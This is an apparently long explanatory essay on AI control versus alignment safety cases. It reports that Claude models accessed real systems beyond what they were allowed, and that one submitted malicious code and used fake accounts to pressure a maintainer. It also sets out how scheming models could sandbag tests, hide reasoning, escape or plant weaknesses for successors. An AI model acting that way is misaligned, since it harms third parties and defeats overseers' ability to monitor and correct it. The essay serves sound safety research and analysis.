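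None of these replies shows that alignment would finish first without a delay. Bushnaq said he would feel better about control if its advocates explicitly combined it with a pause on superintelligence. Greenblatt and Shlegeris do ask companies to delay superintelligence, but they cannot make them agree. If the companies refuse, the likely result is the one described in a reply to Mark Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*: companies would use controlled AI to work out how to control stronger AI, and people would keep trying to contain increasingly intelligent unaligned systems in an increasingly fragile situation. The reply describes Xu's advice as a bet that no part of alignment is philosophically confusing or hard to verify.

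### A second layer, not a foundation

In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Leike answers no, but he is more sympathetic than most critics to delegating alignment research to AI. He co-led OpenAI's 2023 project to do this, and he sees the appeal of using capable models for such research before anyone can fully trust them. A controlled model might find better control techniques, which would make it safe to use the model for more alignment research.

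Leike separates using control as a backup, in case a model that its developer believes to be aligned is not, from using it to justify deploying a model that is not sufficiently aligned. He supports the first use because it is cheap to have a more trusted model score another model's output for suspicious behaviour, and many companies already run similar monitors to catch misuse by customers. Only the second use requires the developer to know exactly how good the control measures are, because a backup is useful even without that knowledge.

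The difficulty is elicitation, because a red team's estimate is only useful if the team knows what the model can do when it tries. Leike grants that this could be easier than alignment, because the team only has to estimate one ability, not make the model do its best at everything, and it can set tasks in which it is obvious whether an attack has succeeded. But he doubts that anyone understands elicitation well enough to have much confidence in the estimate, especially for abilities that are hard to score, such as sabotaging research.

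The red team and the monitor might also share a blind spot. If a developer trains the monitor on human judgements, the monitor may learn to miss the same attacks that people miss. The red team is made up of people, so it may not think of those attacks either. The safeguards would then pass the test even though the model could defeat them.

A reader replied that the red team can compensate by giving the model more help than it would have in practice. The team could tell the model exactly how the safeguards work, let it reason in private, or give it many attempts. If the model still fails, the developer has a margin of safety. If it succeeds only when it can reason in private, the developer must test whether it can hide its reasoning in real use. This makes the estimate more cautious, but the developer still does not know whether the model tried as hard as it could, or whether everyone overlooked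 the same attack.

Redwood corrects a measured 1% to a real 5% to 20%, which already makes it hard to use control as proof that a model is acceptably safe. Shlegeris and Leike therefore agree on more than Leike's title suggests. Both want the safeguards but don't expect them to provide strong assurance.

They differ more on what to do when a company is going to use the model anyway. Leike thinks developers should "build something that you can actually trust". Another of his readers agreed, but expected the race between companies to continue whether or not anyone solved alignment, and saw control as one of the most tractable ways to get help from early AI before it was too late. Leike's argument is good advice for a company that can wait for a trustworthy model, but it is less useful in the desperate situations Shlegeris and Greenblatt have in mind, where even an unmeasured reduction in risk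 is worth having.

Leike writes only about control, but his doubt applies at least as much to inability arguments. A developer who argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability relies on tests in which the model failed to show it, and has no safeguards to fall back on if the elicitation was poor.

### The incidents that control prevents

Under the other three objections, control is at worst less useful than it looks. Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher in Prague, argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that control could do harm. He presents this as a guess about how events might go rather than a proof.

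He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If alignment is failing, the rest of society would have stopped most of the attempts that control would stop, because governments and other institutions make it hard for any single agent to seize power. Without control, a misaligned AI would probably cause a moderately large incident and lose, and this warning might lead people to take alignment much more seriously. With control, the company stops the attempt early and the public hears little about it. The attempts that get through come from more capable AI, which is better at concealment and more likely to win.

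Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every one, five or ten years but not the flood expected every fifty. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

The argument depends on who learns about an incident. Governments regulated aviation safety only after accidents killed people, even where specialists already knew about the problems. Kulveit expects an AI company that stops an attack to announce vaguely that its safety systems worked as designed, because an honest account could threaten the company's existence. He also doubts that a company would shut down a model it had caught sabotaging its work. Companies' behaviour after real incidents is better evidence on this than intuition.

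Greenblatt replied in the comments that the concern was worth taking seriously, but he did not think it made control harmful overall. He thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. To gain power, he wrote, a misaligned AI might run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, sabotage the company's research, manipulate people, or escape and wait for a good opportunity. Only an escape might cause more alarm outside the company than inside it, and even an escape might go unnoticed. In the other cases, if the company does not catch the AI, nobody will. Greenblatt did not expect AI to cause obvious public harm, such as killing people, until it had a plausible chance of winning, and by then a warning would come too late.

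Kulveit expected a fairly smooth range of incidents, from small to catastrophic. He thought secret power-seeking was much harder than open power-seeking, so even quite clever AI would make visible mistakes. His example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which alarmed people in 2023 and attracted others who wanted to "free" it. Proper control would probably have prevented all of that. Greenblatt did not think the episode had done much to motivate society to respond, and did not expect many more like it.

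They also disagree about where the main line of defence should be. Greenblatt wants it between the company and its AI. Kulveit expects AI to strongly influence the people who work with it, including through long and apparently meaningful conversations about alignment, and suspects the more important line may be between AI companies and the rest of the world. Greenblatt sees no reason control could not cover this too, and thinks researchers should study whether AI is leading people astray in damaging ways. Kulveit does not think that would be easy to evaluate.

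Another commenter objected that it seemed "naïvely evil" to let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he was not proposing to create warnings deliberately. The commenter agreed, but said Kulveit was still proposing not to prevent them. In the dam analogy, Kulveit would leave the houses already by the river unprotected because he expected other people to build there later.

Another questioner in the thread asked Kulveit whether, if an escaped AI is a useful warning, it would be even better for a developer to publish the weights of an AI capable of running whole fields of research, so that the public saw the danger for itself. The questioner thought this would kill too many people and make it much harder to slow down afterwards. Those are also reasons to prevent escapes. Kulveit's argument is more plausible for incidents caused by weak AI with no real chance of gaining power,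 but it is not clear that such incidents would be large enough to change anyone's mind.

When a commenter raised a similar worry about *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris made the more general point that alignment research can also prevent the small incidents that would act as warnings. The commenter accepted this for the methods companies use to improve the behaviour of current models, but thought much of that work probably also brought a real solution closer. Control does so only if people use the extra time it gives them.

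Kulveit was more optimistic about control measures that detect an attack after it has happened. He also exempted containment methods with a firmer theoretical basis, which he thought were more likely to work on stronger AI. Part of his objection would be weaker if companies had to publish a full account of what their safeguards caught. The public would then get the evidence without the damage, though people may find a failed attack less alarming than one that hurt somebody.

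## Whether the bar is higher or lower than alignment

Leike's advice to build a trustworthy model rather than rely on control makes control sound like the easier standard, while Redwood Research presents it as demanding. Both descriptions are fair, because a control argument has to hold against a hostile model but usually covers only one model, in one setting, for a limited time.

### Two ways to reach the same number

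Two factors are enough here to express the risk from scheming that Balesni and colleagues split into three:

risk = p × q

Here p is the chance that the model is misaligned, and q is the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if misaligned. Alignment arguments put an upper bound on p, while inability and control arguments put one on q.

Suppose a developer will accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, where the risk is the probability p that the model is misaligned times the probability q that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. If the developer assumes the model is misaligned, then p = 1 and it has to show that q is at most 1%. If it has no safeguards, and a misaligned model would certainly cause a catastrophe, then q = 1 and it has to show that p is at most 1%. The threshold is the same in both cases, so which argument is harder to make depends on whether p or q is harder to bound.

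By the estimates of Redwood's own researchers, neither argument alone brings the risk within the limit. Shlegeris doubts that anyone could get p below 5% in time, and Redwood would treat a measured q of 1% as 5% to 20%. Multiplying a p of 5% by a q of 5% to 20% gives a risk of 0.25% to 1%, which is just within the limit.

That multiplication can mislead, because a model that is good at passing alignment tests may also be good at defeating safeguards. In an invented example, a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 70 are aligned, 25 are misaligned but clumsy, and 5 are misaligned and skilful. A clumsy model has a 2% chance of defeating the safeguards and a skilful one has a 20% chance. If the developer picks a model at random, p is 30%, the average q is 5%, and the risk is 1.5%.

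Now the developer runs alignment tests that expose all the clumsy models and none of the skilful ones. Of the 75 models that pass, five are misaligned, so p falls to about 7%. If the developer still uses the average q of 5%, it will estimate the risk at about 0.3%. But all the remaining misaligned models are skilful, so q is now 20% and the real risk is about 1.3%. The tests cut p by more than three-quarters but the risk by only about a tenth. A developer that assumes p = 1 avoids this mistake, as long as its red team attacks as well as the most skilful model would.

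### Measuring abilities and measuring aims

*Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, rates the arguments on three scales. Practicality is how soon a developer could use the argument, maximum strength is the most confidence it could give, and scalability is how capable a model can be before the argument no longer covers it.

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
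| Inability | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| Control | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Alignment (the model is not faking it) | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |

An argument whose maximum strength is rated strong could bring the risk down to an acceptable level on its own, while one rated moderate would need other arguments alongside it. The table's alignment argument, that the model isn't merely behaving well until it gets a promising chance to misbehave, rates lower than control on strength and no higher on scalability. Clymer and colleagues still expect developers to move from control to alignment as models improve. The ratings are judgements from 2024. Control was rated strong because developers could show a wide margin of error; for example, GPT-4 seemed far from being able to steal its own weights. That margin shrinks as models become more capable.

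Alignment arguments are weaker partly because they have to cover every input a model might meet, including very rare ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest a solution from car design, where each wheel can have separate brakes so that one broken cable doesn't cause a crash. A developer could likewise arrange its models so that harm would require several to misbehave at once. The developer would then only have to rule out failures with a common cause, such as monitors that make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data, or a single malicious prompt that works on all the models. Because this kind of alignment argument relies on models monitoring one another, it already includes a good deal of control.

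Tests of ability have problems of their own. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that causing such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) noted that this approach avoids the harder problem of proving alignment. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use.

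The reviewers asked how much more likely the results were if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave no figures because any would have been too subjective, but an invented example shows why the question matters. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, while a model with it fails one time in five because of poor elicitation or sandbagging. If the model fails, the chance that it lacks the ability rises from 50% to 83%. To reach 99%, the developer would need a test that a model with the ability fails only about one time in 100.

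In both kinds of test, the developer has to infer an ability or an aim from what the model does. Tests of ability still depend less on the model's cooperation, and people have more experience with them. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues considered inability arguments relatively well established. They wrote that control and alignment arguments had no established methods and were untested in the real world, and that more would be at stake by the time developers had to rely on them.

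### One setting or every setting

A safety case covers only the setting it was written for. An alignment argument can be just as narrow, but it could in principle cover many more settings.

In their work on how well decision-makers understand safety cases, Barrett and colleagues tried to apply DeepMind's safety case to an invented company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wants to write their software with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's case was really a control argument, though DeepMind presented it as one about inability, because it assumed the model would work under the oversight that exists inside Google. A customer that buys the model doesn't get that oversight.

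DeepMind's case also dealt with much larger harms. It did not define "severe harm", but the external reviewers took the term to mean losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team had to design new safeguards and had no test results for them yet. It ended up replacing the decision to use the agent with the less risky decision of whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence.

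Barrett and colleagues know of no alignment-based safety case that would hold in every setting. If one existed, any customer could use it, whereas control requires each customer to build its own case. They call this a major structural problem for a technology that millions of organisations build on. Control may therefore be a lower bar than alignment for one company but a higher bar for all of them together.

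The number of companies using a model affects p and q differently. Copies of a model largely share its aims, so p stays about the same as more companies use it. But more companies mean more chances for an attack to succeed. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same misaligned model, and each company's safeguards have a 0.1% chance of failing over a year, well within a limit of 1%. If the outcomes are independent and every company keeps using the model, there is still a 63% chance that at least one attack succeeds during the year.

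Shlegeris's argument that the first attack usually decides the outcome applies here too. If every failed attack exposed the model, and all 1,000 companies then stopped using it, the risk would be only about 0.1%. That depends on the first company telling the others, and it may have commercial reasons not to.

### Four generations of models

RobotCorp's safety case was to last three months, and a change from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would have required a new check. The length of the period affects how much risk a tolerance allows, since a 1% risk every three months adds up to nearly 4% a year.

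Alignment arguments expire too. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model's preferences might drift during long use, too slowly for a short test to reveal. Inability arguments have the additional problem that developers are working to make models more capable, which can make these arguments false. The external reviewers point out that awareness of its own situation makes a model a better product, as do some of the skills that underlie stealth. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes a similar point about control, which also requires the model's abilities to stay below some threshold. Once a model is about as good as human experts, a red team can no longer easily claim that its own attacks are at least as good as the model's.

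To see how the risk builds up, suppose a developer trains four generations of models. Alignment research makes no progress, so p stays at 30%, while each generation is better at getting past the safeguards. The developer accepts a risk of at most 1% per generation.

| Generation | q | Risk if p = 30% | Highest p that meets the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.6% | 50% |
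| 3 | 8% | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 12% | 2.5% |

The third generation fails the test. If the developer stops before using it, the total risk is about 0.9%. If the developer uses all four generations and their risks are independent, the total is about 15%, mostly from the last one. A more cautious developer that assumed p = 1 would stop one generation earlier, because a q of 2% would then exceed the limit.

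The last column shows how much alignment has to achieve as control weakens. The first generation passes even if it is certain to be misaligned. By the fourth, the developer has to be 97.5% sure that the model is aligned. If research halved p with each generation, the four risks would be 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.5%. The total would fall from about 15% to 2.7%, although the fourth generation would still narrowly fail. Whether control gives alignment research useful time or only postpones the problem depends largely on whether p falls like this while q is still low.

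The generations probably wouldn't be independent, since the same company would train them by similar methods. If either all four are misaligned or none is, the total risk is about 14%, slightly lower than before, because it is concentrated in the 30% of cases in which every model is misaligned. If the safeguards also shared weaknesses, so that any attack that worked for an earlier generation would work for a later one, the total would be 12%, the same as for the fourth generation alone.

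Shared misalignment would make catching a model early much more important. A developer that caught the first generation scheming would know the other three were misaligned too. If it used them anyway, the risk would be about 46%.

One generation can also make the next more dangerous. The external reviewers describe how a model could weaken a company's defences and leave gaps for its successor to exploit, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much and become careless. Suppose that all four generations are misaligned or none is, and that the early ones, if misaligned, raise q from 8% to 16% for the third and from 40% to 60% for the fourth. The total risk would rise from 14% to about 20%. A safety case for the first generation would probably miss this, because the catastrophe would happen after the case had expired.

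All these results depend on the 1% limit. With the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example, even the first generation would fail unless p was 10% or less. RobotCorp's team aimed for one in 10,000 but had not justified that figure. Greenblatt doubts that companies will write high-assurance safety cases at all.

### Harm that nobody intends

The formula p × q leaves out accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

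The external reviewers cite both incidents against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's losses were below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Nobody at CrowdStrike had to hide anything. The update went through a privileged channel, and the usual checks failed to stop it. A scheming model with the same access might not need much stealth either.

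To include accidents, the formula needs another term:

risk = p × q + (1 − p) × m

Here m is the chance that an aligned model causes a catastrophe by mistake, and q now covers both attacks and mistakes by a misaligned one. Even if the model is certain to be aligned, the risk is m. In the four-generation example, an m of 1% would add 0.7 percentage points to each generation's risk. The first generation would then be exactly at the limit, and the second would exceed it.

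A true inability argument would cover accidents, since it would show that the model can't cause a catastrophe even by mistake. But DeepMind tested for skills that a schemer would need, and a careless model could do great damage without them. Control measures help with accidents if they don't depend on recognising an attack. For example, RobotCorp's team planned changes to the robots that would limit the damage from any harmful code that got through, whether the agent wrote it maliciously or by mistake.

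### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues object to how AI safety cases handle risk, as well as how late in development they begin. Safety engineers start by listing hazards, or potential sources of harm. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, and record what remains. A designated "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Many AI safety cases start instead with the question of whether the model could cause a catastrophe of a certain size.

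This makes it hard to say when a known fault matters. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only when the model is a scheming superintelligence. They also oppose writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Some researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute had implied that arguments about a company's organisation and culture were relevant only to weak systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a more capable and opaque model may need a more careful organisation around it.

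A developer that assumes p = 1 and adds safeguards has skipped the step in which engineers try to remove the hazard. Feakins and colleagues' worked example includes that step. One of its two hazards is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims behind good behaviour. The developer deals with it throughout the model's life:

- During development, it trains the model to give a more faithful account of its own reasoning, and studies the model's internal workings to see when it recognises a test.
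- When the model goes into use, a second model monitors it for deception.
- After release, the developer checks a sample of the model's work for unfaithful reasoning, and compares the automatic checks with human judgements.

This combines evidence about p with evidence about q, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on either. But the example is only an illustration, and Feakins and colleagues write "X%" wherever a result should go. Anyone filling in those figures would face the same difficulty that led control researchers to assume p = 1. If a training method makes deception 90% less likely, the developer still doesn't know p unless it knows how likely deception was before.

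The same applies to a result that Feakins and colleagues cite as an example of reducing risk. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering, which cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. The models may have developed better aims, or the drop may be partly because they became better at recognising tests.

Defenders of AI safety cases can reply that nobody designs a model the way engineers design an aircraft engine. Traditional safety cases depend on components that engineers understand and on systems that respond the same way to the same input. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no established right answer to judge its output against, and a company may build its product on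 another company's model, which can change without notice. A developer therefore has to rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

Control arguments fit traditional engineering better than inability arguments do. A developer can't read a model's aims from its design, but it can design the permissions, monitors and shutdown procedures around the model and inspect them like any other safety system. An AI safety case can also continue after a model goes into use. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a case still holds and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

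These replies explain why AI safety cases rely so much on testing, but they don't justify the other omissions. DeepMind's reviewers couldn't tell who would use the model inside Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or what oversight would apply. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its argument but didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The reviewers work in the same engineering tradition as Feakins and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from outsiders would be. But a developer could supply most of the missing information without any progress on alignment.

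## What developers' safety arguments rested on in 2025 and 2026

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind tried to establish safety from inability alone. Anthropic's reports on misalignment, the first of which appeared in October 2025, have all relied on a combination of evidence that its models have no dangerous aims, evidence that they could not hide such aims, and safeguards in case Anthropic is wrong. OpenAI's plans from late 2026 also combine alignment with control. So neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has replaced alignment. But Anthropic's evidence for alignment depends on the models being unable to hide dangerous aims, and would lose most of its value if they could.

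### Anthropic's ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's early reports assess the risk of "sabotage", in which a model working inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the pilot report, on Claude Opus 4, as practice for commitments that Anthropic's safety policy might later bring into force. They rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

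Anthropic's full pilot report (2025) drew on Opus 4's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. This was most reassuring about harms that would require long, reliable and undetected work.

In February 2026 Anthropic published two reports. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* dealt with one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and made three main claims about it:

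- **Prior expectations.** Anthropic had experience with earlier models and knew what its training rewarded. Researchers had also found it difficult to produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model even on purpose.
- **The alignment assessment.** Tests before release had found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.
- **Inability to undermine that assessment.** One reason was that the model was not very reliable on complex tasks.

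The other, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covered the whole company. Its section on sabotage had the same structure, starting with prior expectations and the alignment assessment.

In April, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that its staff used heavily and that only some customers could use. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had concealed what they were doing. The company still did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

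| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's position on 15 July. Its most capable model by then was Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that staff were using it to write software and generate training data for other models.

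Anthropic said that recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models prompted the move from "very low" to "low", but that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The change came from what models had done in practice rather than from a failed test of their abilities.

### How the August argument works

By August Anthropic had renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It described eight pathways by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which fall into pairs:

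- **Safety research.** A model could hold back effort across a wide range of safety research, or deliberately undermine a particular piece of it.
- **Future models.** It could leave weaknesses in code for later misaligned models to use, or corrupt the data on which the company trains them.
- **Escape from oversight.** It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission.
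- **Other organisations.** It could undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions within major governments.

Most of these pathways lead to harm only later, through decisions people make or models they train. Model 2 generates training data, so it already has the access that one of these pathways requires.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what it has already seen in its models. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it affects the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in some. For each kind, Anthropic in effect multiplies three factors:

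risk = how likely the misalignment is × how much harm it would lead to × how likely the safeguards are to fail

Six of the report's eight numbered claims support this calculation. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and most of the others depend on it. Claims 2 to 6 fill in the factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
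|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain to exist, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the important dangers. Claim 8 is that probably nobody has made a model misaligned on purpose, because it would be hard to do undetected and few people would have a motive. Both claims are hard to test. The main support for Claim 7 is that Anthropic thought carefully about what could go wrong and did not find a ninth pathway.

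Anthropic relies least on control for pervasive misalignment, the category that covers the scheming model control researchers worry about most. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would have the developer assume that the model is misaligned and show that the safeguards hold anyway. If Anthropic did that, its case would rest on Claim 6, that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose this means 70%. If the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1%, the risk is at most 0.3%. If the developer assumes that the model is misaligned, the limit rises to 30%, which is not low. Anthropic's conclusion about pervasive misalignment therefore comes mainly from an alignment argument, although Balesni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a safety case could not yet rest mainly on one.

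Anthropic gives four reasons why it thinks unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not have it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the resulting behaviour was easy to notice, and Anthropic does not expect ordinary training to produce anything as extreme. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to behave well throughout training and then badly in use. Its alignment assessment gave such misalignment many opportunities to appear, and Anthropic believes the assessment works even on models that suspect they are being tested.

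The experiments with deliberately misaligned models are the weakest of these reasons. They show what misalignment looks like when researchers create it, but misalignment that developed during ordinary training might be less obvious. Anthropic became less confident in this evidence after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Control has a larger role in the other two rows. For harms that the company could still reverse, Claim 5 depends on four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then deal with the problem. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 66%.

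The case for monitoring depends heavily on models making repeated attempts. Monitoring that catches only 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of catching at least one out of ten, but only a 20% chance of catching a model that tries once. A model that misbehaves because it is too eager to finish its task will probably try often, while a scheming model has good reason not to. This is presumably why Anthropic makes the stronger claim about safeguards only for known and context-dependent misalignment.

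A few harms are irreversible, so catching the model afterwards would not help. Anthropic expects these harms to come mainly from a model that escapes or keeps running without permission, and argues that the company would probably stop such a model before serious harm followed. It considers use by customers less dangerous than use inside the company.

### Alignment evidence that depends on inability

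Anthropic defines covert capabilities as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight used to assess and restrain it. Claim 1 supports an inference that several other claims rely on, though it is not a factor in the calculation itself. The inference is that if a model were severely misaligned, Anthropic would have seen some sign of it.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is severely misaligned. The alignment assessment, which would expose 95% of misaligned models that cannot hide their aims but only 10% of those that can, finds nothing wrong. The safeguards would stop 80% of misaligned models that cannot hide their aims and 20% of those that can, and any misaligned model they fail to stop would cause a catastrophe.

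| Chance that the model could hide its aims | Chance that it is misaligned despite passing | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Passing the assessment cuts the chance that the model is misaligned from 10% to about 0.6% if it certainly cannot hide misalignment, but barely changes that chance if it certainly can. Even a 10% chance that the model can hide misalignment makes a catastrophe eight times as likely, because the models that pass the assessment are also the ones most likely to get past the safeguards.

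Claim 1 is also difficult to establish, because a model that is good at deception could deliberately underperform on tests of deception. Anthropic's February report avoided some of this difficulty by pointing to the model's poor reliability on complex tasks, since customers would quickly notice if a model deliberately did badly at all complex work. However, this evidence disappears as models become more reliable.

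Experience with earlier models helps, but it also depends on the models being unable to deceive. Anthropic can be confident that an earlier model was not severely misaligned only if that model could not have hidden its misalignment. It can then argue that the next model is similar. This argument works as long as abilities and aims change gradually from one model to the next and the first models in the series were too weak to deceive anyone.

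Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that abilities and aims might change suddenly with scale, that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Each would make the alignment evidence less reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, was grateful that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed so much, but criticised the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* for conceding objections without changing its conclusions.

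The inability claim has become more prominent. In February, the claim that the model was unable to undermine the assessment came third, after two about alignment, but by August it was Claim 1. Anthropic also included Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which resembles the deference arguments that Clymer and colleagues expected to come last. Such a review might find mistakes, but it cannot independently support Claim 1, because a model able to deceive its overseers could also mislead them in its review.

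### What the incidents add

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems without permission. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

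These incidents are ambiguous evidence about the models' aims, because a model that believes it is attacking a simulated network is not necessarily willing to attack a real one. Anthropic made this argument in a letter to Congress, attributing the incidents to the error rather than to misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about the company that includes the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

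The incidents are clearer evidence about oversight. Anthropic found the first three by using AI to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was in that set.

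An intrusion into a real system had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months without the model needing to hide it. Claim 1 covers only intentional evasion, but the absence of evidence is also uninformative if nobody looks in the right place. The lapse does not directly refute Claim 5, because it occurred during testing and Claim 5 is about models that staff use inside the company. It does suggest caution about the steps in the argument that assume misbehaviour happens where the company monitors and that the monitoring catches it.

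Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, though it relies on one Claude model to judge what others did.

An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to attribute to a mistake. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.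 Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty.

The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. A developer who relied on the model's answers to questions about ethics could easily have overestimated how well the model would behave.

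Anthropic had not reviewed these transcripts when it published the August report, and it said so in its discussion of known misalignment. It therefore assessed Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, without one of the most relevant pieces of evidence. But the incident may support Claim 1, because the model misbehaved in about a fifth of the runs and left records that its testers could read, which a model that was good at hiding would not do. A model can be more misaligned than its developer thought and still not be very good at concealing it. Anthropic's argument can hold in that case as long as the visible misbehaviour stays well short of a catastrophe.

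### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports three times. It accepted the overall rating each time but was less satisfied with the arguments. Its access has varied considerably.

For the pilot report, Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, a draft of its internal review, and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR also asked Anthropic for specific assurances about the models the report was meant to cover, and followed up in writing and in interviews. One of those questions led Anthropic to notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. This matters for covert capabilities because a developer who reads a model's reasoning for signs of scheming has to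 know whether training has made that reasoning less revealing.

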